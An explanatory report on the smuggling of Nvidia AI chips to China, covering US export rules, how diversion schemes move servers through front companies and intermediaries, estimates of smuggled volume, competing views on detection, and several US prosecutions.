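# AI chip smuggling networks: how many parties each scheme needed, and who exposed it or could have

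## US chip export controls and the companies between factory and buyer

AI chip smuggling is the movement of advanced processors, most of them designed by the American company Nvidia, to buyers whom United States export law bars from having them. The best-documented destination is China. In the usual method, called diversion, a firm in a country where sales are legal orders the chips, and someone then moves them to a buyer or country not named on the papers. Each diversion needs several firms, and each firm has people who handle the order, the paperwork or the goods. Any of them could in principle tell the authorities, so how long a scheme can last depends partly on how many people take part and what each of them knows.

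### Which chips, and which rules

The controls date from 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, restricted advanced computing chips and computers built around them (BIS, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, 2023). The regulations set performance limits rather than naming products. The relevant Nvidia models in the smuggling cases are the A100, the H100, the H200 and, from the later Blackwell generation, the B200 and B300. Under the conversion rates behind Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a research non-profit's study of smuggling, an A100 counts as about a third of an H100 and a B200 as about two and a half H100s.

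The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives a military reason for the controls. According to its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), China uses advanced chips to speed up military planning, run autonomous weapons and radar jamming, and improve calculations for nuclear and hypersonic weapons design.

In October 2023 BIS tightened the limits and closed a gap involving foreign subsidiaries. Since 17 November 2023, a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations) has needed a licence wherever it takes delivery. A smuggler who buys through a Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese firm therefore has to hide the ownership as well as the destination.

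BIS next issued the "AI diffusion rule" on 15 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule would have required a licence for advanced chips almost everywhere, with easier terms for favoured countries. Companies had until 15 May to comply. On 13 May, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would withdraw the rule, according to A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded*. The controls returned to their December 2024 state, according to Miller & Chevalier's *Trade Compliance Flash*.

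Under the restored rules, an exporter needed a licence for destinations in country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, which included neither Malaysia nor Singapore. A Singaporean company without a Chinese parent could therefore order a rack of B200 servers from an American maker without BIS approval. The law still restricted sales based on who owned the buyer and what the seller knew about where the goods would end up, but both limits depended on the private firms in the sale asking questions.

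Even the ownership limit was unclear for a while. The diffusion rule had moved it into a section of the regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then declined to enforce, and exporters began to ask whether it had lapsed. BIS did not answer until 31 May 2026, when it stated in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the requirement had applied throughout. A seller who supplied a Chinese firm's Malaysian branch during that year of uncertainty may have misread the law without lying to anyone, and a prosecutor would have to take that into account.

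In July 2025, Malaysia introduced its own permit requirement for all exports, transhipments and transits of high-performance US-origin AI chips, with immediate effect, as The Star's *Malaysia tightens export controls on US-origin AI chips* (2025) reported. The legal basis looks narrower than the trade ministry's announcement. The directive rests on a catch-all clause of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which covers goods not on the national control list. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* says that exporters must notify the Strategic Trade Secretariat at least 30 days ahead if they know or believe the chips may serve a restricted use. A smuggler is unlikely to report his own cargo, so if the rule changes anyone's behaviour, it is more likely that of honest shippers, who must now report their doubts to the Secretariat.

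Washington meanwhile reopened part of the direct trade. The White House first announced a new policy on 8 December 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put it into law on 15 January. BIS previously presumed it would refuse licences for China, but it now judges applications for the H200 and weaker chips case by case. The exporter must show, among other things, that an independent US laboratory will test each shipment and that total sales to China and Macau will not exceed half of what American customers bought. The B200 and B300 are too powerful to qualify. The change covers only exports from the United States, so BIS still presumes it will refuse a licence to re-export an H200 from Malaysia to China.

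The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) made the largest revision on 16 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, five countries where BIS finds the risk of diversion unacceptable. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. The rule also formally rescinds the diffusion rule.

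The rule's other main part covers renting chips. BIS had held since a 2009 advisory opinion that selling computing time over a network is not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully use chips in a Malaysian data centre even if it could not lawfully own them. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the regulators' measure of computing speed. That is roughly the combined rating of 760 H200s. BIS adds that its older controls already covered some of these arrangements, such as those in which a Chinese company used more than half of a site's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*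 (2026) calls BIS's assertions about past deployments contestable. Nearly all the smuggling cases began before November 2026, so the older rules apply to them.

### One server's route

A company in Malaysia that wants a server with Nvidia chips can buy through several channels, described in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Some customers buy directly from Nvidia. Others buy from a server maker, such as Supermicro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte or HPE, which builds the chips into machines. Many buy through one or two more intermediaries, from a reseller that gets its stock from a distributor.

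On the longest of these routes, Nvidia sells the chips to the server maker and holds the invoice for that sale. It does not ordinarily see where the finished server goes, though it can get involved when an order is very large. Press reports quoted by Epoch AI describe a $120 million order, placed through a broker, that led Nvidia to send its own staff to check the installation.

The server maker knows the serial numbers and the price, and should also know the declared end user, the organisation that is supposed to run the chips. BIS recommends that sellers collect a signed certificate giving the customer's line of business, the delivery and installation addresses, and the headquarters and parent company of both customer and end user. In a diversion, this certificate will often contain the main false statement, signed by a named person.

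Distributors come next. Only a few are big, including TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics. They seldom deal with the end user and may know the final customer only from a form. Resellers are numerous, mostly small and spread across the world. Because they talk to the buyer, they are well placed to notice a front company, a firm that poses as the real buyer or seller to hide that party's identity, though a reseller may itself be a front company.

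Before the server leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder (the firm that arranges shipping and customs papers) must file the shipment's details electronically with the government and obtain a number as proof of filing. The carrier then issues an air waybill or, for sea freight, a bill of lading, which describes the goods and names the parties. BIS, the Census Bureau and the customs service can read the electronic filing, but the public cannot. The forwarder may know nothing beyond what its client typed into the form. But a second forwarder that books an onward flight from Kuala Lumpur to Hong Kong has direct evidence that the goods did not stay at the destination listed in the first set of papers.

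A warehouse writes a receiving report for the crates and keeps an inventory. Its staff can see whether the quantities match, how long the crates stay, who collects them and whether anyone changes the labels. At the end of the route, the data centre operator installs the servers and supplies power and cooling. BIS advises sellers to get a written statement from the operator that the end user may operate there and that the building can run the servers, and preferably to visit or send an auditor.

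Fewer records exist after delivery. The general US record-keeping rules do not include inventory logs, according to Avellar and Grunewald. One class of pre-approved data centres had to keep these logs and report twice a year, but the November 2026 rule abolished that class, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An inspector checking whether 500 servers are still in place may find only a record of how many the exporter shipped.

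The shipping documents also prove little by themselves. Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks as low in effectiveness, since people can forge papers and hide behind layers of companies, and they think it unfeasible to track every chip through resellers. But the documents do show who had a chance to notice the smuggling. At least seven firms on this route handle the server or its paperwork, and most of them can do their ordinary job while relying on someone else's false statement.

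### What counts as knowing

Whether such a firm has broken the law often depends on its "knowledge". No one may proceed with a transaction knowing that a violation has occurred or is about to occur. Part 772 of the Export Administration Regulations defines knowledge to include both certainty and awareness of a high probability that something is so or will happen. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of facts, which BIS calls "self-blinding". A salesman who never asks for the installation address because he suspects the customer is a front is not protected by his ignorance.

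Red flags connect the definition to daily business. They are warning signs, and a seller who meets one has a duty to inquire before shipping. The guidance of May 2025 lists eleven for AI chips. Several concern the customer's history and appearance:

- it bought no such chips before October 2022, or its purchases jumped afterwards;
- it gives a home address for a quantity no individual could use;
- it has almost no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the one in another language;
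- its address matches or resembles that of a party on a US restriction list, such as the Entity List of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence.

Other warning signs concern the place of delivery: the installation address is unknown, the consignee is a freight forwarder or a mail centre, the "end user" turns out to be a virtual office, or the data centre's operator cannot confirm that it has the electricity and cooling. BIS also tells sellers to check whether a new customer was founded after October 2022. A salesperson with internet access can spot most of these signs, but not the onward flight out of Malaysia, because the person who sees it usually works for another company.

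According to Avellar and Grunewald, Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does with the goods unless they knew, in this broad sense, that it meant to divert them. US law also covers foreign resellers. BIS can fine them on its own authority, but a criminal case requires a Justice Department indictment and usually extradition.

A knowing participant is aware that the declared buyer or destination is false. An unwitting one performs a step because it was deceived or didn't ask. The legal test is different, so a forwarder that asked nothing is unwitting by this definition but may still have had knowledge in law, if the signs were strong enough and it chose to ignore them. Such a firm has little solid information to report and some reason to fear reporting it.

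The November 2026 rule also requires an exporter supplying a data centre to obtain information on how the site checks its customers, including whether Chinese companies own or control any of them. If the operator will not provide enough information, Holland & Knight read the rule as presuming that the exporter knows of the forbidden use. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) describes the refusal more mildly, as a red flag that the exporter must resolve before going ahead.

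### How much gets through

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China. CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* reported the range as a number of chips, but a single B200 counts as two and a half H100s. Epoch's separate estimate of physical chips runs from 211,000 to about 1.1 million, with a median of 466,000. Both ranges are 90 per cent intervals, and neither includes computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad.

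Epoch estimated the figure in two ways, first from the export side. It collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which together allege the diversion or disappearance of about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases make up nearly 90% of that total, one involving Supermicro employees and the other Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Because most of the allegations remain unproven, Epoch lowered the total to account for false or overstated claims and for chips that may never have reached China. It then raised the total to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of about 530,000.

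To scale up from detected chips to a total, Epoch guessed that about a quarter of diverted computing power is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent (a note to the same study says 60). It based this on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, reasoning that one arrest can reveal years of earlier shipments. Without the other adjustments, 282,000 detected H100-equivalents would mean about 350,000 in total at an 80 per cent detection rate and 2.8 million at 10 per cent. Judging how fragile the networks are also requires knowing how often schemes come to light, but Epoch's estimate assumes that rate and so can't be used as evidence of it.

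Epoch's second estimate started from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise. Epoch multiplied the likely number of dealers in 2024, between 38 and 150, by a very wide range of yearly sales per dealer, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median was about 700,000, with an upper bound of 2.3 million. The blended range has a lower upper bound, but Epoch notes that averaging the two sets of simulations narrows the interval, so the added precision comes partly from the averaging itself.

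Earlier estimates overlap with Epoch's. Grunewald and Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think-tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, within a range of 20,000 to 800,000. They too relied partly on Chinese listings. CNAS (2025) describes a search of three online marketplaces that found 132 offers of controlled chips, implying a stock of around 100,000 H100s, and calls the data patchy and likely unreliable. Epoch borrowed much of its market model from that work, so the agreement between the two estimates is weaker support than it looks.

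In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records of servers shipped from Malaysia to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of these imports in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch calls the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. However, two countries' customs statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, and the totals do not identify the chips inside the servers.

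## Four views on what exposes a smuggling network

Americans who want to stop chip smuggling disagree about what exposes it. Some lawmakers and researchers expect insiders to report it once the government pays and protects them. Supporters of location verification, a technical check of where a chip is, would rather rely on records and the chips themselves. Nvidia maintained until recently that its own controls and the difficulty of moving the machines kept the problem small. Former Commerce Department officials and some members of Congress say the department already had good leads and failed to use them.

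Some people hold more than one of these views. Erich Grunewald, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), has argued in print for both insider awards and location checks, and he expects them to work better together.

### Insiders will talk if the government pays and protects them

Senators Mike Rounds (R-SD) and Mark Warner (D-VA) introduced the Stop Stealing our Chips Act in April 2025. The bill would have BIS pay whistleblowers out of the fines it collects, and would forbid employers to retaliate against them. Warner's reason, given in his office's *Warner, Rounds Introduce Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American AI Chips* (2025), was that "too often, violations of these laws go unreported and undetected." The bill's findings, printed in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), add that people who report violations accurately "play a significant role" in helping the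 authorities.

Few in Congress have objected. The House version has sponsors from both parties (Office of Rep. Tom Kean, Jr., *Kean, Johnson Introduce Bill to Protect American AI Chips*, 2025) and cleared committee by 43 votes to 1 in April 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*). The Senate passed its bill unanimously a month later (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026), before the full House had voted.

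*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) makes the fullest argument for awards. The paper, which is also the source of the Center for a New American Security's smuggling estimate, starts with how little anyone outside a scheme can see. BIS had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, and it spent about $55 million on enforcement in 2024, less than the likely profits from three smuggling cases that journalists described that year. BIS relies on exporters to report suspicious buyers, but an exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules wilfully, so companies have an incentive to know as little as possible about where their chips end up.

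Independent researchers are no better placed to expose chip smuggling into China. They traced Western chips to Russia because Ukrainian soldiers recovered Russian weapons that could be opened and inspected. Nobody in China has a similar reason to collect evidence, and a Chinese citizen who helped would risk punishment. The remaining potential sources are the people who handled the deal.

Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, identifies the likely informants as employees of exporters, server makers and distributors, and of resellers and data centre operators in the countries that chips pass through. Some would be knowing participants, and game theorists would call it defection if they reported the scheme, whether or not the authorities already suspected it. Others would be honest employees who noticed that the paperwork did not match the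 crates.

Grunewald's main example is a violation that nobody inside reported. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made chips for the Chinese company Huawei, which US rules forbade. This came to light only when the research firm TechInsights took a Huawei chip apart and recognised the workmanship. By then, millions of chips had gone to China. Grunewald calculates that an insider who spoke up halfway through could have earned more than $150 million. He assumes a fine of $1 billion, which officials were reportedly considering, and the highest award rate the bill allows. At the lowest rate, the award would be about $50 million.

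The example is weak because TSMC's factory staff may have had nothing to report, however large the award. According to IAPS's *Issue Brief*, Huawei got the chips through front companies, and those companies may have deceived the staff as well.

The bill copies a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. The SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 informants. Grunewald and Fist infer from the award rates that the informants' reports contributed to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. In one case, three insiders at the brokerage Merrill Lynch shared $83 million after the firm paid a $415 million settlement. Merrill was a large American company that could afford to pay, but many chip resellers are small firms in Singapore or Malaysia. Grunewald concedes that BIS may be unable to collect from them, in which case the informant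 gets nothing, but he replies that server makers and large distributors do have assets in the United States.

Besides money, Grunewald and Fist want confidentiality, protection from dismissal, possible visas for foreign informants and quick decisions. Grunewald writes that an insider will probably not risk a career for "a decade of grinding uncertainty".

IAPS cites a Singapore case as direct evidence that insiders will talk. An anonymous tip there led to three arrests in a case involving $390 million worth of servers. No American award was on offer, which suggests that some people talk for other reasons. But because the tip was anonymous, it could have come from a competitor rather than an insider.

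### Records and the chips themselves must give it away

The person who sets up a diversion chooses whom to tell. Grunewald and Fist, using reporting by The Information, a technology news site, describe a $120 million order for about 2,400 H100s by a company in eastern China. A Malaysian broker helped the buyer register a shell company in Malaysia, with its own website and email address. The broker then rented space in a Malaysian data centre to hold the chips for as long as an inspector might come. Some weeks later the chips went to China.

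By that account, the seller, the data centre's staff and any inspector could all have been honest. Only the buyer and the broker had to know about the smuggling, and both stood to profit from it. Offering an award to everyone else on the route would not have helped, because they had no information to report.

Smugglers can also repeat such a scheme quickly and cheaply. Grunewald and Fist write that setting up a shell company online takes hours or days and a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to see through it. They conclude that occasional visits can't keep up, and they want Nvidia to enable a feature that verifies roughly where a chip is from its responses to servers at known locations. A bipartisan bill of May 2025 would have required such a feature within six months. Exporters would then have had to tell BIS whenever they could no longer confirm that a chip was outside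 the forbidden countries.

Avellar and Grunewald rate this kind of check as highly effective, equal to a physical inspection and better than a video inspection. No regulator was using it for export control when they wrote, so the rating is a forecast. They also note that it reveals little while the chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and that any single method can probably be evaded. They would use alerts from the chips to decide where to send inspectors.

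To show that inspections alone are weak, they cite the 2026 indictment of three men connected with Supermicro. Prosecutors allege that after the real servers had gone to China, the men filled a site with non-working replicas bearing labels and serial-number stickers, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. The allegations are unproven, and Supermicro's co-founder, one of the accused, denies the charges, according to CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say*.

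*5G CATS*, by Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), engineers at Texas A&M University, makes the case more bluntly. It observes that in several American prosecutions, investigators pieced the diversions together from shipping and payment records, months or years late, and says, "The chips themselves reported nothing." The point about delay is fair, but it concerns how investigators proved the cases. A phone call from a disgruntled partner might have made someone pull those records, and the paper's point doesn't tell us whether that happened.

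*Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from CSIS, another Washington think-tank, recommends certifying chip distributors, allowing only pre-approved logistics firms to carry the goods, and replacing paper waybills with digital ones that are harder to fake. The logistics firms would have to report to BIS, so some that would otherwise have carried smuggled chips unwittingly would become informants because the law required it, without an award.

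None of this requires believing that insiders always keep quiet. Grunewald plainly doesn't believe it, and wants to pay them. The stronger claim that the people who know about a scheme are too few and too loyal to be useful depends on the facts of each scheme.

### Company checks and prosecutions are enough

Nvidia gave its view in November 2025, after prosecutors charged four people with sending its chips to China through a front company. Its spokesman John Rizzo, quoted in Maruccia's *Federal authorities take down criminal network smuggling Nvidia GPUs to China*, called the company's export controls "rigorous" and said they extended to sales of older chips on the second-hand market. He argued that the size and complexity of data centres make smuggling "extremely difficult and risky", and said Nvidia does not support or repair restricted products.

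Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further that year. "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion," he said, as quoted in *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation carried by The Business Times. He thought it implausible that anyone could divert servers as tall as a wardrobe and as heavy as an elephant.

This position is more than a company defending itself. Nvidia has said that illicit trade would burden its business, and Grunewald and Fist, who are not allies of the company on this subject, explain that this could be true because rampant smuggling might lead Washington to restrict sales to the countries that chips pass through. Washington did so in November 2026. Chip companies also have their own tools against smuggling. Their trade association lists software that scans for suspicious orders, contracts that forbid resale,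 audits of distributors and anonymous reporting lines for employees, though it doesn't say which companies use which.

Prosecutors have brought large cases without a whistleblower award law or chips that report their location. FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) lists indictments from November 2025, December 2025 and March 2026, and calls the last, the Supermicro case, a major success for federal law enforcement.

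Refusing to repair smuggled chips, however, makes them worth less without exposing the smugglers. Prices also suggest that the trade was less risky than Rizzo claimed, since sellers who expected to be caught would normally charge more. In the press reports that Grunewald and Fist collected, smuggled chips in 2024 didn't cost much more than legal ones in the United States and arrived within weeks.

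The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute focused on national security, draws a harsher lesson from the same Supermicro indictment, seeing "a clear failure of industry self-policing". Prosecutors accuse a co-founder of the company and two associates of conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of servers to Chinese customers, partly through the company's Taiwan office. If they are right, a company's checks are weakest against people senior enough to get around them. FDD wants Congress to write stricter due diligence into law, limit Chinese firms' access to American chips wherever those firms operate, and give BIS more money to work with the FBI. These recommendations are all worth considering even if the defendants are acquitted, but FDD's claim that self-policing failed relies heavily on a case that no court has decided.

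Some of the evidence that Nvidia's own checks are weak does not depend on any trial. The New York Times found that about three dozen of Nvidia's 42,000 employees worked on trade compliance. From spending disclosures, job listings and LinkedIn profiles, the newspaper also estimated that Nvidia had spent more since 2022 on lobbying in Washington than on expanding that team. Dent (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse* that US officials had pointed to gaps in the company's due diligence.

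Nvidia has since given up much of the position. In testimony reported by Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*, Huang told senators that the supply chain was very complicated, with "all sorts of leakages", and that Nvidia had very little visibility once its direct customers resold the systems. The company has also moved much closer to the people who want chips to report their location. It now plans to make some AI data centres outside the United States use a tracking tool, and to hire three compliance and security officers who will report to Huang, according to The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026).

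### Officials already have the leads

In December 2026, four people familiar with the Commerce Department's enforcement arm alleged to CBS News that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other senior officials had held up dozens of investigations into Nvidia chips, and that frustrated investigators had begun taking their cases to the FBI. "Cases died inside Commerce," a former official told CBS. Lutnick's spokesman called any claim of interference "completely false". If the former officials are right, a new informant would only have added another stalled investigation.

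Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, made a similar complaint in a letter to Lutnick on 15 November 2026. She wrote that the department had delayed restrictions on Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company under investigation, despite repeated national security warnings. Two days later, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*, the Commerce and Justice departments published a timeline of their inquiry, which Commerce had opened in 2024, and promised to enforce the law against any criminal conduct.

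The officials spoke to CBS anonymously, saying they feared retribution, so outsiders can't check how close each of them was to the decisions. Investigators also tend to believe in their own cases, and a supervisor may close one because the evidence is thin. The account carries more weight than a general complaint because the officials say some of the leads they passed to the FBI grew into cases involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. Court files and agency records could eventually confirm or refute that.

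A milder version of this view is that officials fail to use leads because they are overwhelmed. Matt Borman, then a senior export control official at Commerce, joked in 2024 that his staff spent 100 per cent of their time on Russia, another 100 per cent on China and another 100 per cent on everything else. Grunewald and Fist add that BIS is reportedly reluctant to fine a company unless it can show that the company actually knew of the violation, although the law doesn't require such proof for a civil penalty. In December 2024 the majority staff of a Senate investigations subcommittee urged BIS to charge companies that fail to look into red flags with "knowing" violations.

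More agents would help an overworked office, but they would do little for one whose leaders did not want the cases. IAPS addresses only the problem of overwork. It argues that informants would bring more and better leads, with documents and context that save investigators' time. BIS also received a 23 per cent budget increase for the 2026 fiscal year.

### Four questions on which the views part

Much of this disagreement is about facts that someone could in principle establish. For instance, the number of firms on a route matters less than the number of independent people who must know that the declared buyer or destination is false. Suppose, for illustration, that each knowing participant has a 2 per cent chance of reporting in any year. The chance that at least one reports is about 10 per cent with five participants and about 64 per cent with fifty. This calculation assumes that they decide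 separately, but five relatives who share the profits may behave more like one person.

The case for awards would be stronger if messages and invoices showed that warehouse workers, engineers and salespeople at several companies understood the plan. Evidence that two or three partners owned the front companies and lied to everyone else would instead strengthen the case for records and location checks.

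People who know about a scheme are of little use to the authorities **unless they gain by reporting it**. BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction. If it imposed and fully collected the maximum fine on a $100 million diversion, the fine would be $200 million and the award would be between $20 million and $60 million. The insider must weigh that award against lost income, possible prosecution and the anger of former partners. The case for awards would be stronger if BIS collected fines from small foreign resellers and if participants who came forward received lighter punishment. It would be weaker if resellers went bankrupt, fines went unpaid, or informants lost their jobs or went to prison.

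The useful evidence on **whether a report leads to action** is mostly dates: when a tip arrived, when officials first searched or questioned someone, and when they made an arrest or closed the file. Prompt action on most credible tips would count against the former Commerce officials' account. Long delays would support it, but would not by themselves show interference. If investigations of every kind of export slowed, a staff shortage would be the likelier cause. If investigations involving Nvidia's customers stalled while comparable ones went ahead, the allegation of interference would look much stronger.

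The last disagreement is over **whether anyone can find a diversion without an informant**. The relevant evidence is what first made investigators suspicious in each case. Cases in which a seller spotted a false customer and told BIS before officials asked would support Nvidia's old position. Supporters of technical checks need cases that began with a mismatch in customs data or a missing chip, or a field trial in which people try hard to fool the location check and fail.

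Court papers are an imperfect guide to what exposes a smuggling network. Prosecutors often have good reason to protect a source, so there may have been an informant even if the indictment doesn't mention one. Court papers also cover only the schemes that somebody exposed. If networks with many talkative members are easier to catch, the known cases will make smuggling look easier to expose than it is.

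## US front companies and small resellers: five prosecutions

A Californian company that sells a server to another Californian company is not exporting it, so it needs no licence from BIS unless it knows that the buyer plans to send the server to China. The buyer can then ship the server abroad and choose what to write on the shipping papers. In five cases brought between August 2025 and October 2026, US prosecutors accuse people of using small US companies this way, or of ordering servers in the name of foreign firms that were never going to keep them.

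Most of this section describes allegations. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texas businessman, pleaded guilty and admitted his part. The other accounts come from indictments, criminal complaints (sworn statements by investigators, which a judge must accept before an arrest) and prosecutors' public statements. The tables list the parties to each scheme. In the last column, "alleged" means that prosecutors describe the party as a knowing participant, and "unclear" means that the published facts could also fit a party that took part unknowingly.

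### ALX Solutions

ALX Solutions started in El Monte, near Los Angeles, shortly after the October 2022 export controls. The two people behind it, Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang, exported restricted chips to China without a licence until July 2025, according to the complaint outlined in the Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint*. Prosecutors value the goods at tens of millions of dollars. Freifeld reported for Reuters that the goods included Nvidia H100s.

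Investigators searched export records, business records and company websites, and found at least 21 shipments to shipping and freight-forwarding companies in Singapore and Malaysia. A forwarder normally handles goods for someone else, so paperwork that names one as the recipient leaves out the real customer. None of these companies had paid ALX. The payments came from companies in Hong Kong and mainland China, one of which sent $1 million in January 2024. This suggested that the real customer was in Hong Kong or mainland China.

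Prosecutors also say that ALX falsely labelled a shipment in December 2024. The processors inside needed a licence for export to China, and neither the company nor its owners had applied for one.

| Party | Part in the scheme | Charged? | Knew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang | Ran ALX | Charged | Alleged |
| ALX Solutions | Exported the chips | Named, uncharged | Alleged, through its owners |
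| Suppliers of the chips | Sold to ALX | Unnamed | Unclear |
| Shipping and forwarding firms in Singapore and Malaysia | Received the shipments | Unnamed, uncharged | Unclear |
| Companies in Hong Kong and China | Paid ALX | Unnamed, uncharged | Unclear |

The forwarders were well placed to report the shipments. They could see their own names on papers for expensive chips they had not bought, and someone must have told them where to send the boxes next. ALX's bank could see Chinese companies paying a small firm in El Monte, but it had no reason to know where the crates went. Whoever supplied the chips could have noticed that ALX was founded at about the time the export rules began. BIS's guidance of May 2025 lists this as a warning sign, but it came out after the 21 shipments had left.

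Agents searched ALX's office in the week before the arrests and took both suspects' phones, which held messages about shipping controlled chips through Malaysia to evade US law. A judge would have wanted some evidence before allowing the search, so the messages probably confirmed an existing suspicion. Prosecutors did not explain in their announcement what first drew attention to ALX. Someone may have tipped off investigators, but a new company sending restricted chips to a forwarder in Malaysia might also stand out in a routine check of export filings.

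At the first hearing, in early August 2025, a magistrate judge released Geng on a $250,000 bond and set a later date to decide whether to detain Yang. The court took no pleas that day and scheduled the arraignment, where defendants normally enter them, for 11 September. The charge carries a maximum of 20 years in prison.

### Janford Realtor

The arrest of four people prompted Nvidia to defend its export controls in November 2025. One of them, Brian Raymond, 46, of Huntsville, Alabama, was the chief executive and sole owner of a distributor licensed to sell Nvidia processors, according to the indictment as summarised by Fortune (2025). If the charges are true, an approved seller of Nvidia's chips helped with the scheme.

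The Justice Department names the others as Hon Ning Ho, 34, a US citizen living in Tampa, Florida; Cham Li, 38, a Chinese national living in San Leandro, California; and Jing Chen, 45, a Chinese national in Tampa on a student visa. According to court papers described by Maruccia, Ho acted as agent for a front company called Janford Realtor, and Li managed the venture. Raymond allegedly received $2 million from Janford. Money for him and other sellers arrived by wire transfer from China, and the group used false contracts and shipping documents.

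Prosecutors count four exports, according to The Edge Singapore. Two took 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and law enforcement disrupted the other two. By Epoch AI's conversion rate, 400 A100s have about as much computing power as 130 H100s. Maruccia also lists H100s, ten HP supercomputers and at least 50 H200s, and says the H200s reached China. This conflicts with the prosecutors' count, under which only A100s got through and the newer machines must have been in the disrupted exports.

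| Party | Part in the scheme | Charged? | Knew? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hon Ning Ho | Agent for Janford Realtor | Charged | Alleged |
| Cham Li | Managed the venture | Charged | Alleged |
| Jing Chen | Member of the alleged conspiracy | Charged | Alleged |
| Brian Raymond | Supplied processors through his own distributor | Charged; the distributor is unnamed | Alleged |
| Janford Realtor | Front company | Named, uncharged | Alleged, through those who ran it |
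| Other sellers | Supplied equipment | Unnamed, uncharged | Unclear |
| Recipients in Malaysia and Thailand | Handled the goods on the way to China | Unnamed, uncharged | Unclear |
| Senders of the wire transfers from China | Paid the sellers | Unnamed, uncharged | Unclear |

The other sellers had good reason to be suspicious. Their customer had the name of an estate agency, wanted data-centre processors and paid with money from China. A seller who asked about the customer's line of business, as BIS recommends, would have needed a convincing answer. This doesn't prove that the sellers knew where the chips were going, since a property company could in principle invest in a data centre. But any of them could have reported the order without being part of the plan.

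Li may also have talked about his work. According to SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, he allegedly boasted that his father had done the same work for the Chinese Communist Party. The boast may have been empty and isn't reliable evidence about his father, but whoever heard it learned something about Li's business. The listener may have been a customer, a fellow conspirator or someone working for the government.

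The disrupted exports show that investigators knew about the group before it had finished, but not how they found out. Agents could have had a source in the scheme, or could have stopped a shipment at the border and traced it back to the group. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, used the case to argue for chips that report their location. Such a check might have flagged the 400 A100s after they left the United States, if it worked on chips that old, but investigators disrupted the last two exports without it.

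Agents arrested Ho and Chen in Tampa on 19 November 2025, and both appeared in court there the same day, according to the Justice Department. Agents also arrested Raymond and Li that day, and all four had appeared before a judge by the evening of 20 November.

### Hao Global and Operation Gatekeeper

Hsu, 43, ran a company called Hao Global from Missouri City, near Houston. *DOJ announces arrests, charges against two Chinese men over alleged smuggling*, from the newsletter realamericasvoice, reports that he and the company pleaded guilty on 10 October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. They falsified the shipping papers to hide the goods and the recipients. The Justice Department says Hsu and Hao Global received more than $50 million in wire transfers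 from China.

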